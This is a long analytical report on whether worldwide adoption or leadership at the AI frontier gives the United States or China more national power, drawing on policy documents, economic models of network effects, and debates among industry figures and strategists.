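# Global AI adoption versus leadership at the frontier: which gives a nation more power

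## What adoption share and frontier leadership mean

The governments of the United States and China both treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power and have published plans to lead in it. People disagree about what leading means. A country might lead because the rest of the world uses its chips, cloud services and models. It might lead because its laboratories build the most capable systems first. Or it might lead because its own factories, hospitals, ministries and armed forces use AI better than other countries' do, wherever the AI came from.

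Governments usually say they want all of these at once, but some decisions help one aim and hurt another. Advanced AI chips are scarce, so selling a shipment to a cloud company in Southeast Asia leaves fewer for American laboratories to train their next models, but it also wins a customer for American technology. An official who thinks worldwide use brings lasting power will want to approve the sale, while a colleague who thinks power depends on having the best model may want to block it, though both want the United States to win.

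Policymakers disagree about whether adoption or frontier leadership decides the AI competition, within Washington as well as between Washington and Beijing. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption and scale, and calls these "different theories of how AI competition is won". That is a fair first sketch, but the White House has also defined winning by market share. David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, said in June 2025 that it would count as winning if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute (computing power) in five years, MeriTalk reported. He also wanted the United States to out-innovate China and build the most computing power.

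### One request, several nations

AI services rely on several layers of technology, which the industry calls the AI stack: chips, the data centers and clouds that house them and rent out their computing power, models, and applications. One application is GoFood, the food-delivery service of the Indonesian company GoTo. To interpret searches, GoTo uses Sahabat-AI, a language model that handles Javanese, Sundanese and three other local languages and has helped turn more searches into completed orders, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia's GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*.

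The model's nationality is harder to state, because it has an Indonesian name but is built on American models. GoTo began the project with Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. According to NVIDIA, the American chip designer, the Indosat team made an early version by taking Llama 3 8B, a model from the American company Meta, and training it further on Indonesian text, with the Indian firm Tech Mahindra as a partner. A later, much larger version builds on Llama 3.1, and Featherless' *Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT* (2025) lists AI Singapore as a co-developer.

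Sahabat-AI runs on GPU Merdeka, a cloud service owned by an Indosat subsidiary. Fortune (2025) reported that all the data and hardware serving the model stay in Indonesia or on users' own servers. But the hardware comes from abroad. The model needs only two H100 chips, which Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

In Nairobi, other countries can supply the same layers. A New York Times report, excerpted in Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*, describes Kenyan entrepreneurs who use free Chinese models to streamline legal and business services. A lawyer who asks such a tool to summarize a contract is using a Kenyan application and a Chinese model. *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* (Njaaga, 2026) explains that developers can download the Chinese systems, install them locally and retrain them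 on their own data, so the model may run on a nearby server. The chips in that server may well be American. In Uganda, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2026) built the two models for Ugandan languages described in *Sunflower* on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, an arrangement like Jakarta's but with China in America's place.

A figure for America's or China's "share of AI" means very little unless the reader knows which layer of the technology it describes. At a data center in Abilene, Texas, Nvidia supplies the chips, Crusoe builds the site, Oracle operates it, and OpenAI provides the models and applications. All four companies are American. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the 2025 presidential order on exporting American AI, used this example in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* to illustrate a "full stack." Ball also explained why the order covers more than chips.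 American companies might build data centers abroad, perhaps with taxpayer-funded loans, only for the customers to run Chinese models in them. Ball would count that as a strategic loss even though chip sales would rise.

### The terms of the dispute

*Adoption share* is the part of worldwide AI use that runs on one nation's products, measured separately at each layer of the stack. Use is usually measured in *tokens*, the small pieces of text, often short words or parts of longer ones, that models read and write. In an invented example, the world's AI systems process 100 trillion tokens in a week. American chips handle 80 trillion, and Chinese models process 50 trillion, many of them on American chips. The American adoption share is then 80 percent at the chip layer and at most 50 percent at the model layer. The United States would have won by Sacks's yardstick but not by Ball's.

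Companies also set prices by the token. In August 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced a price of $0.15 per million input tokens for its model GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Prices differ so widely between models that a nation's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of revenue. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) noted that American companies earn far more from their models even though Chinese ones are popular with cost-conscious developers.

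*Inference* means running a trained model to answer requests, as the two chips in Jakarta do. Training produces the model beforehand, and at the frontier it takes far more hardware. American companies now put hundreds of thousands of AI chips into their data centers for training and inference. The distinction has shaped policy because a government can try to sell chips to the world for inference while keeping the training of the best models at home.

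An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A hosted model stays on its maker's servers, and customers send requests to it. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the provider of a hosted model can monitor its users, cut them off or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Meta could not switch off Sahabat-AI, for example. Most leading Chinese laboratories release open weights. OpenAI and Google also have open-weight models, but they reserve their most capable systems for services they control, Scientific American reported.

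The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, including those their makers have not released. A nation's *frontier lead* is the number of months by which its best models precede another nation's equally capable models. If an American model first manages a demanding task in January and a Chinese model first matches it in August, the lead on that task is seven months. A lead can hold steady while both countries improve very fast. A small gap in test scores can correspond to a long or short lead, depending on how quickly scores are rising. Outsiders mostly compare release dates, which are an imperfect guide because a laboratory may withhold a finished model for months.

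*Transformative AI* is AI that can do most of what expert humans do, with effects at least as large as those of an industrial revolution. The Trump administration already describes AI in similar terms, and the Atlantic Council quoted it calling AI an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Some Chinese companies talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common label for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), but Chan told the committee that the Chinese state has a less dramatic goal, a general-purpose technology to speed up manufacturing, health care, research and public services.

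### Official strategy to the end of 2025

China was the first to publish a long-range plan. Its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to catch up with the leading nations by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The American government's most consequential early moves were the restrictions the Biden administration placed in October 2022 and October 2023 on exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools.

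On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the same administration extended the controls to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the policy, called the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips without restriction. In other countries, except those Washington regarded as adversaries, buyers without special status shared a national cap equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and security with American ones. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward the cap. Companies that met strict security standards could buy more, in some cases up to 320,000 chips over two years.

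The Biden White House wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails" and, in the same document, wanted frontier training to stay at home. This rule tried to achieve both, with a quota as the compromise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, contrasted the rule's controls with President Trump's promotion of American technology overseas. The two administrations' methods did differ, but their aims were closer than that contrast suggests.

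The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected that it would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) pointed out that the announcement only began the rescission. The formal regulation was still to come, and in the meantime the department told its staff not to enforce the old rule. Officials did not give up on control, and on the same day they warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train or run Chinese models.

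The new administration's strategy followed on July 23, 2025. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, contains all three ideas of leadership. The administration said America must have the most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them. At home, it identified the bottleneck as slow adoption by large, established organizations, not a shortage of models. Abroad, it promised to export the full AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that unmet demand would send those countries to America's rivals. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open-weight models because they could become standards in business and research around the world.

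An executive order issued the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), turned the export promise into a program. Groups of companies would propose packages covering hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government would back the chosen ones with loans, guarantees and other finance. Ball has since admitted that asking companies to form such groups was a mistake, and that the order left people inside and outside government unsure what "the stack" was. Companies had been waiting for the Commerce Department to clarify the definition when the department asked them whether it needed clarifying.

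Days later, on July 26, China presented its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at a conference in Shanghai. The plan's thirteen points call for worldwide adoption of AI, cross-border open-source communities, computing infrastructure and training for developing countries, and a larger role for international standards bodies, with the United Nations as the main channel. A country that accepts the offer of open models and shared infrastructure may end up with a good deal of Chinese technology, although the plan does not call for buying it. In July 2026, Beijing added another plan for international cooperation on AI.

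In August 2025, the State Council, China's central government, issued the domestic counterpart, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It ordered the integration of AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It also set targets for the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are less demanding than they sound, because the devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and home appliances. Ordinary replacement of old phones could bring China much closer to the targets without changing how a factory or a hospital works.

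### Where the two countries stand, and what divides their strategists

At the end of 2026, the United States still has the most capable models, by a margin of months, as well as better chips and far more money. Chan reported that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, compared with about $53 billion over three years at Alibaba. China has the stronger open-weight models, builds power plants much faster, and has the manufacturing base to put AI into robots and vehicles in large numbers. Its individual chips are still worse than American ones, but they are taking over its home market. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models, were all Chinese, though they trailed the American ones in capability.

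There are three rival views on which measure matters most. The *adoption-first view* is that worldwide use of a nation's AI stack brings more lasting power than leading at the frontier. The *frontier-first view* is that the nation with the most capable AI decides the outcome, whatever its adoption share. The third view is that *domestic diffusion*, the spread of AI through a nation's own economy, government and armed forces, matters more than either.

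## The case for putting worldwide adoption first

David Sacks expects adoption to decide the AI competition, as it usually has among software companies. In June 2025 he told an audience in Washington that regulators want to restrict and control technology while Silicon Valley wants people to adopt it, and that diffusion "is how technology companies win", MeriTalk reported. He wanted American technology to become the standard. He would call it a defeat if Huawei, the Chinese maker of the Ascend chips, held 80 percent of the market in five years, according to CIO Dive. He defended AI deals with the Gulf states on the same grounds, warning that a refusal would "push them into the arms of China", GovCIO Media reported.

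Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, has said that "the metric is market share." He meant share of the whole stack, which he wants for both economic dominance and national security, and he suggested measuring it by counting tokens, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. Reliable counts for Chinese systems would be hard to get. In September 2025, Krishnan said the world should use American chips and models, "not Chinese models or Chinese chips". As an example of the policy at work, he cited an agreement that commits partners in the United Arab Emirates to build data centers aligned with the United States and buy American chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

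The White House makes a different argument to foreign governments. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the White House science office said that no country can realistically build the whole AI stack alone. He said real sovereignty means owning the best available technology and using it for one's own people. A government that takes this advice keeps control of its data center while buying American technology.

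Daniela Muhaj and Mark Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, make the case from outside the administration and the chip industry. They describe the frontier as a premium segment with high prices and few buyers, "not a volume market". Most customers want something affordable that works in their language and on the infrastructure they have. Competitors can observe frontier systems, copy enough of what they do, and sell the result cheaply or give it away. If those alternatives spread first, developers learn them and governments write them into procurement rules. Switching then becomes expensive, and the United States could keep the top of the market but lose the rest.

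Muhaj and Kennedy still consider American leadership at the frontier necessary but insufficient. They would add cheaper mid-range models, secure open-weight models, and export finance that covers more than equipment.

### From users to influence

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described the first steps of the argument in the most detail. In Dwarkesh Patel's April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, he said that developers most need an installed base, a large number of computers already in use that can run their software. There are several hundred million Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in the world, and every big cloud company rents them out. Developers therefore write for Nvidia first, using CUDA, the company's software for programming its chips.

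Developers who work on a computing platform leave behind libraries, frameworks and bug fixes. A startup that builds on Nvidia's CUDA gets all of this, and when something crashes, the fault is probably in the startup's own code rather than in the platform. Good tools attract more users, and more users attract more developers, a cycle that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, calls a flywheel.

A rival chipmaker starts without those tools, so it may struggle to sell even a good chip, and with few sales it has less money to develop the next one. Axios reported that Krishnan defended exports of older American chips to China by arguing that they take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress.

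The last step in the argument is that market share leads to national power. The supplier's country gains income that its companies can spend on research, other companies have to make their interfaces compatible with its products, and governments that run on its technology have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The AI Action Plan predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* builds a national strategy on that prediction. But a company can dominate a market without giving its government anything it can use, and Huang's evidence about developers doesn't settle whether the US government would gain.

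Huang would also profit from the policy he recommends. Nvidia has roughly 85 percent of the world GPU market (Fortune, 2026), and he has said that its share in China fell from 95 percent to zero (Fortune, 2025). AEI, a Washington think tank, described his goal as an American stack covering 90 percent of the world. Few people know more than Huang about how developers choose chips, but his claim that China already has plenty of chips calls for more caution because it makes the sales he wants look harmless.

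### Why a lead can feed on itself

Economists say a product has a *network effect* when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, 1985) describes several kinds. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, which become more useful as more people own them. It can also be indirect. When more people own the same type of computer, programmers write more software for it, which makes it more useful to each owner. Huang's flywheel relies on this indirect effect.

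In their model, a customer gets r + v(y) − p from a product, where r is what the product would be worth to that customer if nobody else used it, v(y) is the extra value of an expected network of y users, and p is the price. Customers have to buy before they know how big each network will be. If they all expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. So the same products and costs can lead to one winner or several surviving sellers, depending on what buyers expect. This gives Sacks a reason to talk about becoming the standard, because buyers who believe him help make it happen.

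W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how an early lead can become permanent when technologies improve with use. He had set out the algebra in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order, choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if A's lead in users is larger than this:

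lead needed = (B's advantage for this buyer) ÷ (value that each additional user adds)

Beyond that point, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so A wins every later sale and its lead keeps growing. Luck can decide which technology gets such a lead first. If buyers who prefer A switch once B is 30 buyers ahead, and those who prefer B switch once A is 10 ahead, A takes the market about three times in four, though it may not be the better technology.

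An installed base protects an inferior product less as rival products become interchangeable with it. In an example with invented numbers, a rival is better than the established product by 20 units of value, and each million users adds 1 unit to the product they use. A new buyer will still pick the established product if it leads by more than 20 million users. If engineers write software that makes the two products partly interchangeable and this halves the network benefit, the lead has to exceed 40 million. If the products become fully interchangeable, all users belong to one network, and no lead in users can make up for the inferior product.

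Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility and firms with small ones tend to favor it. So Nvidia's rivals have good reason to want tools that let programs written for one chip run on another.

Lock-in also has limits. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't revive a technology that the market has shut out, but that large ones, which Beijing can afford, can swing the whole market and drive out the leader. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that others had modeled network effects badly and applied the idea too freely, since ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems it describes. For instance, the owner of a better product can subsidize early customers until its network is large enough. Nvidia did something similar with CUDA, losing money on it for most of 20 years, by Huang's account, before the investment paid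 off. A patient rival with state backing could try the same.

### Customers who use several products

Katz and Shapiro assumed that each customer buys at most one brand, and Arthur assumed that each buyer chooses once. Neither assumption fits AI models very well. A developer can use a service such as OpenRouter to send easy requests to a cheap Chinese model and difficult ones to an American model, then change the mix the next week. The developer also gains little when another million people start using the same model. Because this network benefit is small at the model layer, a country would need an enormous lead in users to keep customers from switching to a better or cheaper rival.

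A ministry that has trained its staff on one system, connected its records to it and signed a five-year contract won't leave over a small difference in price. Muhaj and Kennedy point out that governments in emerging markets plan digital infrastructure over several years and avoid suppliers whose access rules keep changing. A predictable export policy may matter more for keeping such customers than the number of other users.

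The network effect is stronger for chips, because software written for one chip runs poorly on another until someone adapts it. Patel doubted that this locks in Nvidia's most important customers. Five big cloud companies supply about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and they can afford engineers to adapt their own software. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Patel added that AI is getting good at writing the low-level code that makes a model run fast on a particular chip, since a computer can easily test whether the code works. If so, switching chips will become cheaper, and Nvidia will need a larger lead to be equally protected from competitors.

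Huang replied that the cloud companies mostly buy Nvidia's chips to rent to outside customers, who want the most widely used system. He called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", and blamed its choice on his own failure to invest in it early, when Google and Amazon did. He also said that Nvidia's engineers can often double the speed of a laboratory's software. Patel observed that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in. Huang answered that drivers can easily change car brands but computing is different, and pointed to x86 and Arm, the processor designs that most personal-computer and phone software runs on. Those examples support him on the tens of thousands of smaller companies that can't afford to rewrite their software. Patel has the better evidence on the largest laboratories, because Anthropic has already made the kind of switch that Huang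 describes as hard.

### American chips under Chinese models

Sacks's argument also depends on countries that buy American chips going on to use American models and applications. China is a counterexample. Huang told Patel that China is the world's largest contributor of open models and that its developers build them on Nvidia's technology. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Huang opposed a ban and called open models such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "excellent".

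Two days later Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that credits open-source software with giving generations of engineers a shared foundation. Twenty-five companies signed it, and none sells access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out. The phrase "American stack" obscures a difference between what Nvidia and Krishnan want. Nvidia still makes a sale when a Chinese model runs on its chips, but Krishnan would consider that half a success at best, because he wants the world to use neither Chinese chips nor Chinese models.

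Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this part of the argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and owns Nvidia shares, thinks it matters little whose chips are used if China supplies the electricity, the models and the applications. He also denies that exports to China currently win any market. Nvidia sells every chip it can make, so a sale to a Chinese company only diverts a chip from a buyer elsewhere. He does not expect the sales to create lasting dependence, because Beijing wants its own chip industry and will shut Nvidia out as soon as Huawei can meet demand. Axios reported that Beijing had already told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

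A year earlier, in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Mowshowitz had made a similar charge against Sacks and Krishnan. He wrote that the future depends on who ends up with the computing power, and that they were acting as if it depended on revenue from making chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, has made the objection in the adoption-first camp's own terms. He argues that chips sold to China help improve Chinese models, which then take market share from American ones.

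Huang's best answer concerns the fit between a model and a chip. He told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, released a model on Huawei's chips first. Mowshowitz couldn't see why anyone should care which hardware runs a particular model a little more efficiently. But the gain may be larger than that. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel explains that DeepSeek designed parts of its model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that it runs poorly on Google's TPUs. He estimates that designing the model, the low-level code and the chip together can multiply several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. If DeepSeek designed its next models for Huawei's chips instead, a company in Nairobi or Jakarta that wanted to run them would have a reason to buy Huawei's servers. Demand for chips would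 then follow demand for models, the reverse of what Sacks expects.

This makes Huang's worry reasonable, though not yet urgent. Dwarkesh Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C chip at between a third and a half that of Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best. On those figures, a model would have to suit Huawei's design two or three times better than Nvidia's for the two chips to perform equally. Huawei could make up some of the gap by using more chips or charging less, but it would need chips to spare for export. Sacks had warned about Huawei data centers abroad, and Mowshowitz asked where they were.

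Much of this criticism applies to sales to China, not to the rest of the adoption-first case. An American company that sells India a data center along with American models isn't strengthening DeepSeek. Such a sale still uses up scarce chips, but Huang expects the shortages to ease within two or three years. If he is right, the United States could keep its chips at home now and compete for foreign customers later. It would lose little by waiting wherever customers can easily switch.

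Krishnan noticed that people's reactions to the interview depended on what they thought of the leading laboratories. Those who expected AGI within a few years tended to side with Patel, and those who didn't with Huang. Mowshowitz thinks Huang's case fails either way. Sacks doesn't expect one model to pull far ahead of the others, because in August 2025 he counted five American companies competing closely at the frontier and judged that open models gave 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. When the differences are that small, low prices and an established customer base can decide a market. But if one country's models became better by 2,000 units in the example above instead of 20, its rival would need a lead of more than two billion users to keep its customers.

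## The case for putting the frontier first

Strategists who put the frontier first expect the best AI to pull far ahead of the rest. They argue that AI will speed up AI research, so a country with a small lead will soon have a large one. Its far better AI will bring it better weapons, stronger cyber forces and faster science. With those advantages, it can overpower a rival even if the whole world uses the rival's weaker products. It will probably take the rival's customers too, because most people prefer the better product. If all of this is right, it matters little who sells the most chips and models in 2026.

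Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that countries with superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts) would completely dominate countries without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

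Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 14, 2026) makes a more cautious version of the case. It divides the competition between the United States and China into four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution (whose AI stack the world economy runs on) and resilience (keeping politics stable through the economic upheaval). Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects capability to cause the largest geopolitical changes and also to win customers. But it concedes that "intelligence alone is not sufficient". China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

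Aschenbrenner's claim is much stronger than Anthropic's. He thinks the first country to build superintelligence could dictate to everyone else, while Anthropic claims only that capability matters more than adoption. Many objections to the frontier-first view count against his claim but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic illustrates its view with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centers, and curbed distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and Chinese companies sell AI only to a small group of autocracies. In the other, Washington has done none of this, and Chinese models are a few months behind. Beijing gets more out of its models by deploying them faster, and Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through the world's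 cheaper markets.

In both of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, capability and market share rise and fall together. Anthropic doesn't describe a scenario in which American models are two years ahead but most of the world uses Chinese ones, although that case would best distinguish its view from the adoption-first view. Its second scenario is close to what Muhaj and Kennedy predict, since China gains ground with cheaper products that are good enough.

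Anthropic, like Nvidia, would profit from the policies it recommends, which in Anthropic's case would hold back Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that Anthropic's paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Aschenbrenner has an interest too. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

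### How a small lead could become a large one

The first step in the case is Aschenbrenner's argument, in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), that AI researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At the time, better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, or about 100,000-fold over a decade. He expected a leading laboratory to be able to run AI systems equal to 100 million human researchers, and soon to run them at ten times human speed or more.

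Aschenbrenner estimated that a research workforce hundreds of thousands of times larger would speed up progress only about tenfold. He considered chips the most important bottleneck, because researchers need them to test their ideas and hiring more researchers doesn't create more chips. He expected a tenfold gain because automated researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that most projects could use three to ten times less computing power if people avoided bugs and ran only the most informative tests. He also thought the last parts of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, and guessed that this would cause a delay of a couple of years.

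Faster progress makes the same lead in time worth more:

gap in capability = lead in time × speed of progress

If one country is six months ahead of its rival and AI starts improving at ten times its ordinary speed, the gap grows from half a year of ordinary progress to five years. The rival doesn't close it by speeding up in turn, because it is still following the same path six months later. The gap shrinks again when progress slows.

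Faster research can widen the gap in capability even if the lead in months stays the same. To lengthen the lead itself, the leader needs an advantage its rival can't easily copy. Anthropic thinks computing power will be that advantage, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. It expects this effect to strengthen as models do more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

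AI was already speeding up AI research by late 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. At double speed, a six-month lead is worth one year of progress at the earlier pace, compared with Aschenbrenner's figure of five years.

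Other measurements are harder to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that since early 2026 OpenAI's base models have been getting better at predicting text about seven times faster than before. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, and when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of human research arrived at once. Naam (2026) reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks of the length of tasks AI completes reliably inside the companies were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

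Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), they argue that returns to research usually diminish and that the final limits will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. China is strong in some of these. Aschenbrenner estimates that it built about as much generating capacity in the decade to 2024 as the United States has in total. If the leader slows at such a limit, the rival will catch up soon after its own systems start improving themselves.

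*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models a leading and a following economy that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they own. Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of the runs, depending on conditions such as how long the initial lead lasted, the leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. According to Sytsma's summary, AI speeding up its own progress played a part in 96 percent of those cases. When it did, the leader typically took about ten years to reach that point, and sometimes only three.

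These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He also assumed that AI can fully replace human labor, and he measured income, not military power. Still, the results support Aschenbrenner's view that self-improvement is important, though the typical time of ten years is much longer than he expected. In 82 of the 4,000 runs, the leader reached the same dominance without self-improvement, nearly always by spending its income from AI on more hardware. Sacks and Krishnan could cite those runs, since foreign customers are one source of that income.

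### From the laboratory to the armed forces

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to support the military step of his argument. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credited the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided weapons, stealth and sensors. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

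This calculation assumes that weapons development would also speed up tenfold, including the work in factories and at test ranges. If it only doubled in speed, a three-year lead in AI would amount to a six-year lead in military technology, which is useful but much smaller than the gap in the Gulf War.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can refuse that enemy's demands, even if its tanks are outdated. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and undermined the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought it could undermine that ability. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors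 for every enemy missile.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counters this with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so hackers can't easily disrupt them. Nobody can test what a superintelligence might invent, but the idea that it could disable a nuclear arsenal is the weakest part of the strong claim. An attacker would have to disable almost every warhead at the first attempt, because the defender needs only a few to survive.

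Even a more modest military advantage requires an army to put the new model into service. Anthropic expects this to take "weeks, not years", but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes that forecast in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society gives more immediate evidence against it in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), where he writes that the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. By some reports, the planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Graylin says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays.

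A lead at the frontier can make up for slow procurement if it is long enough. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model seven months before a Chinese laboratory finishes an equal one, and the Pentagon needs 12 months to certify the American model. If the Chinese army needs only three months, it will have its model in service two months before the Americans do. With a lead of 24 months, the Americans would be first by 15 months.

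Cyber operations are the best case for Anthropic's timetable, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, finds software vulnerabilities on its own and can combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. Graylin replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched Mythos at cybersecurity. But a lead of a few weeks may be enough to break into a power company and leave a way back in. That would give whoever had the better model a real advantage, though not nearly enough to subdue a nuclear power.

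RAND's testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes two ways AI could shift the balance of power: a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that cripples an enemy's defenses in a single strike, and a broad change in military strength as armed forces adopt AI at scale. A laboratory's lead could be decisive in the first case, but in the second, a country with a slightly weaker model could gain more if its armed forces adopted it faster.

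### Whether rivals would wait

A government that believed Aschenbrenner would have a strong reason to act before its rival finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. A country about to lose the AI competition might similarly consider attacking its rival's data centers.

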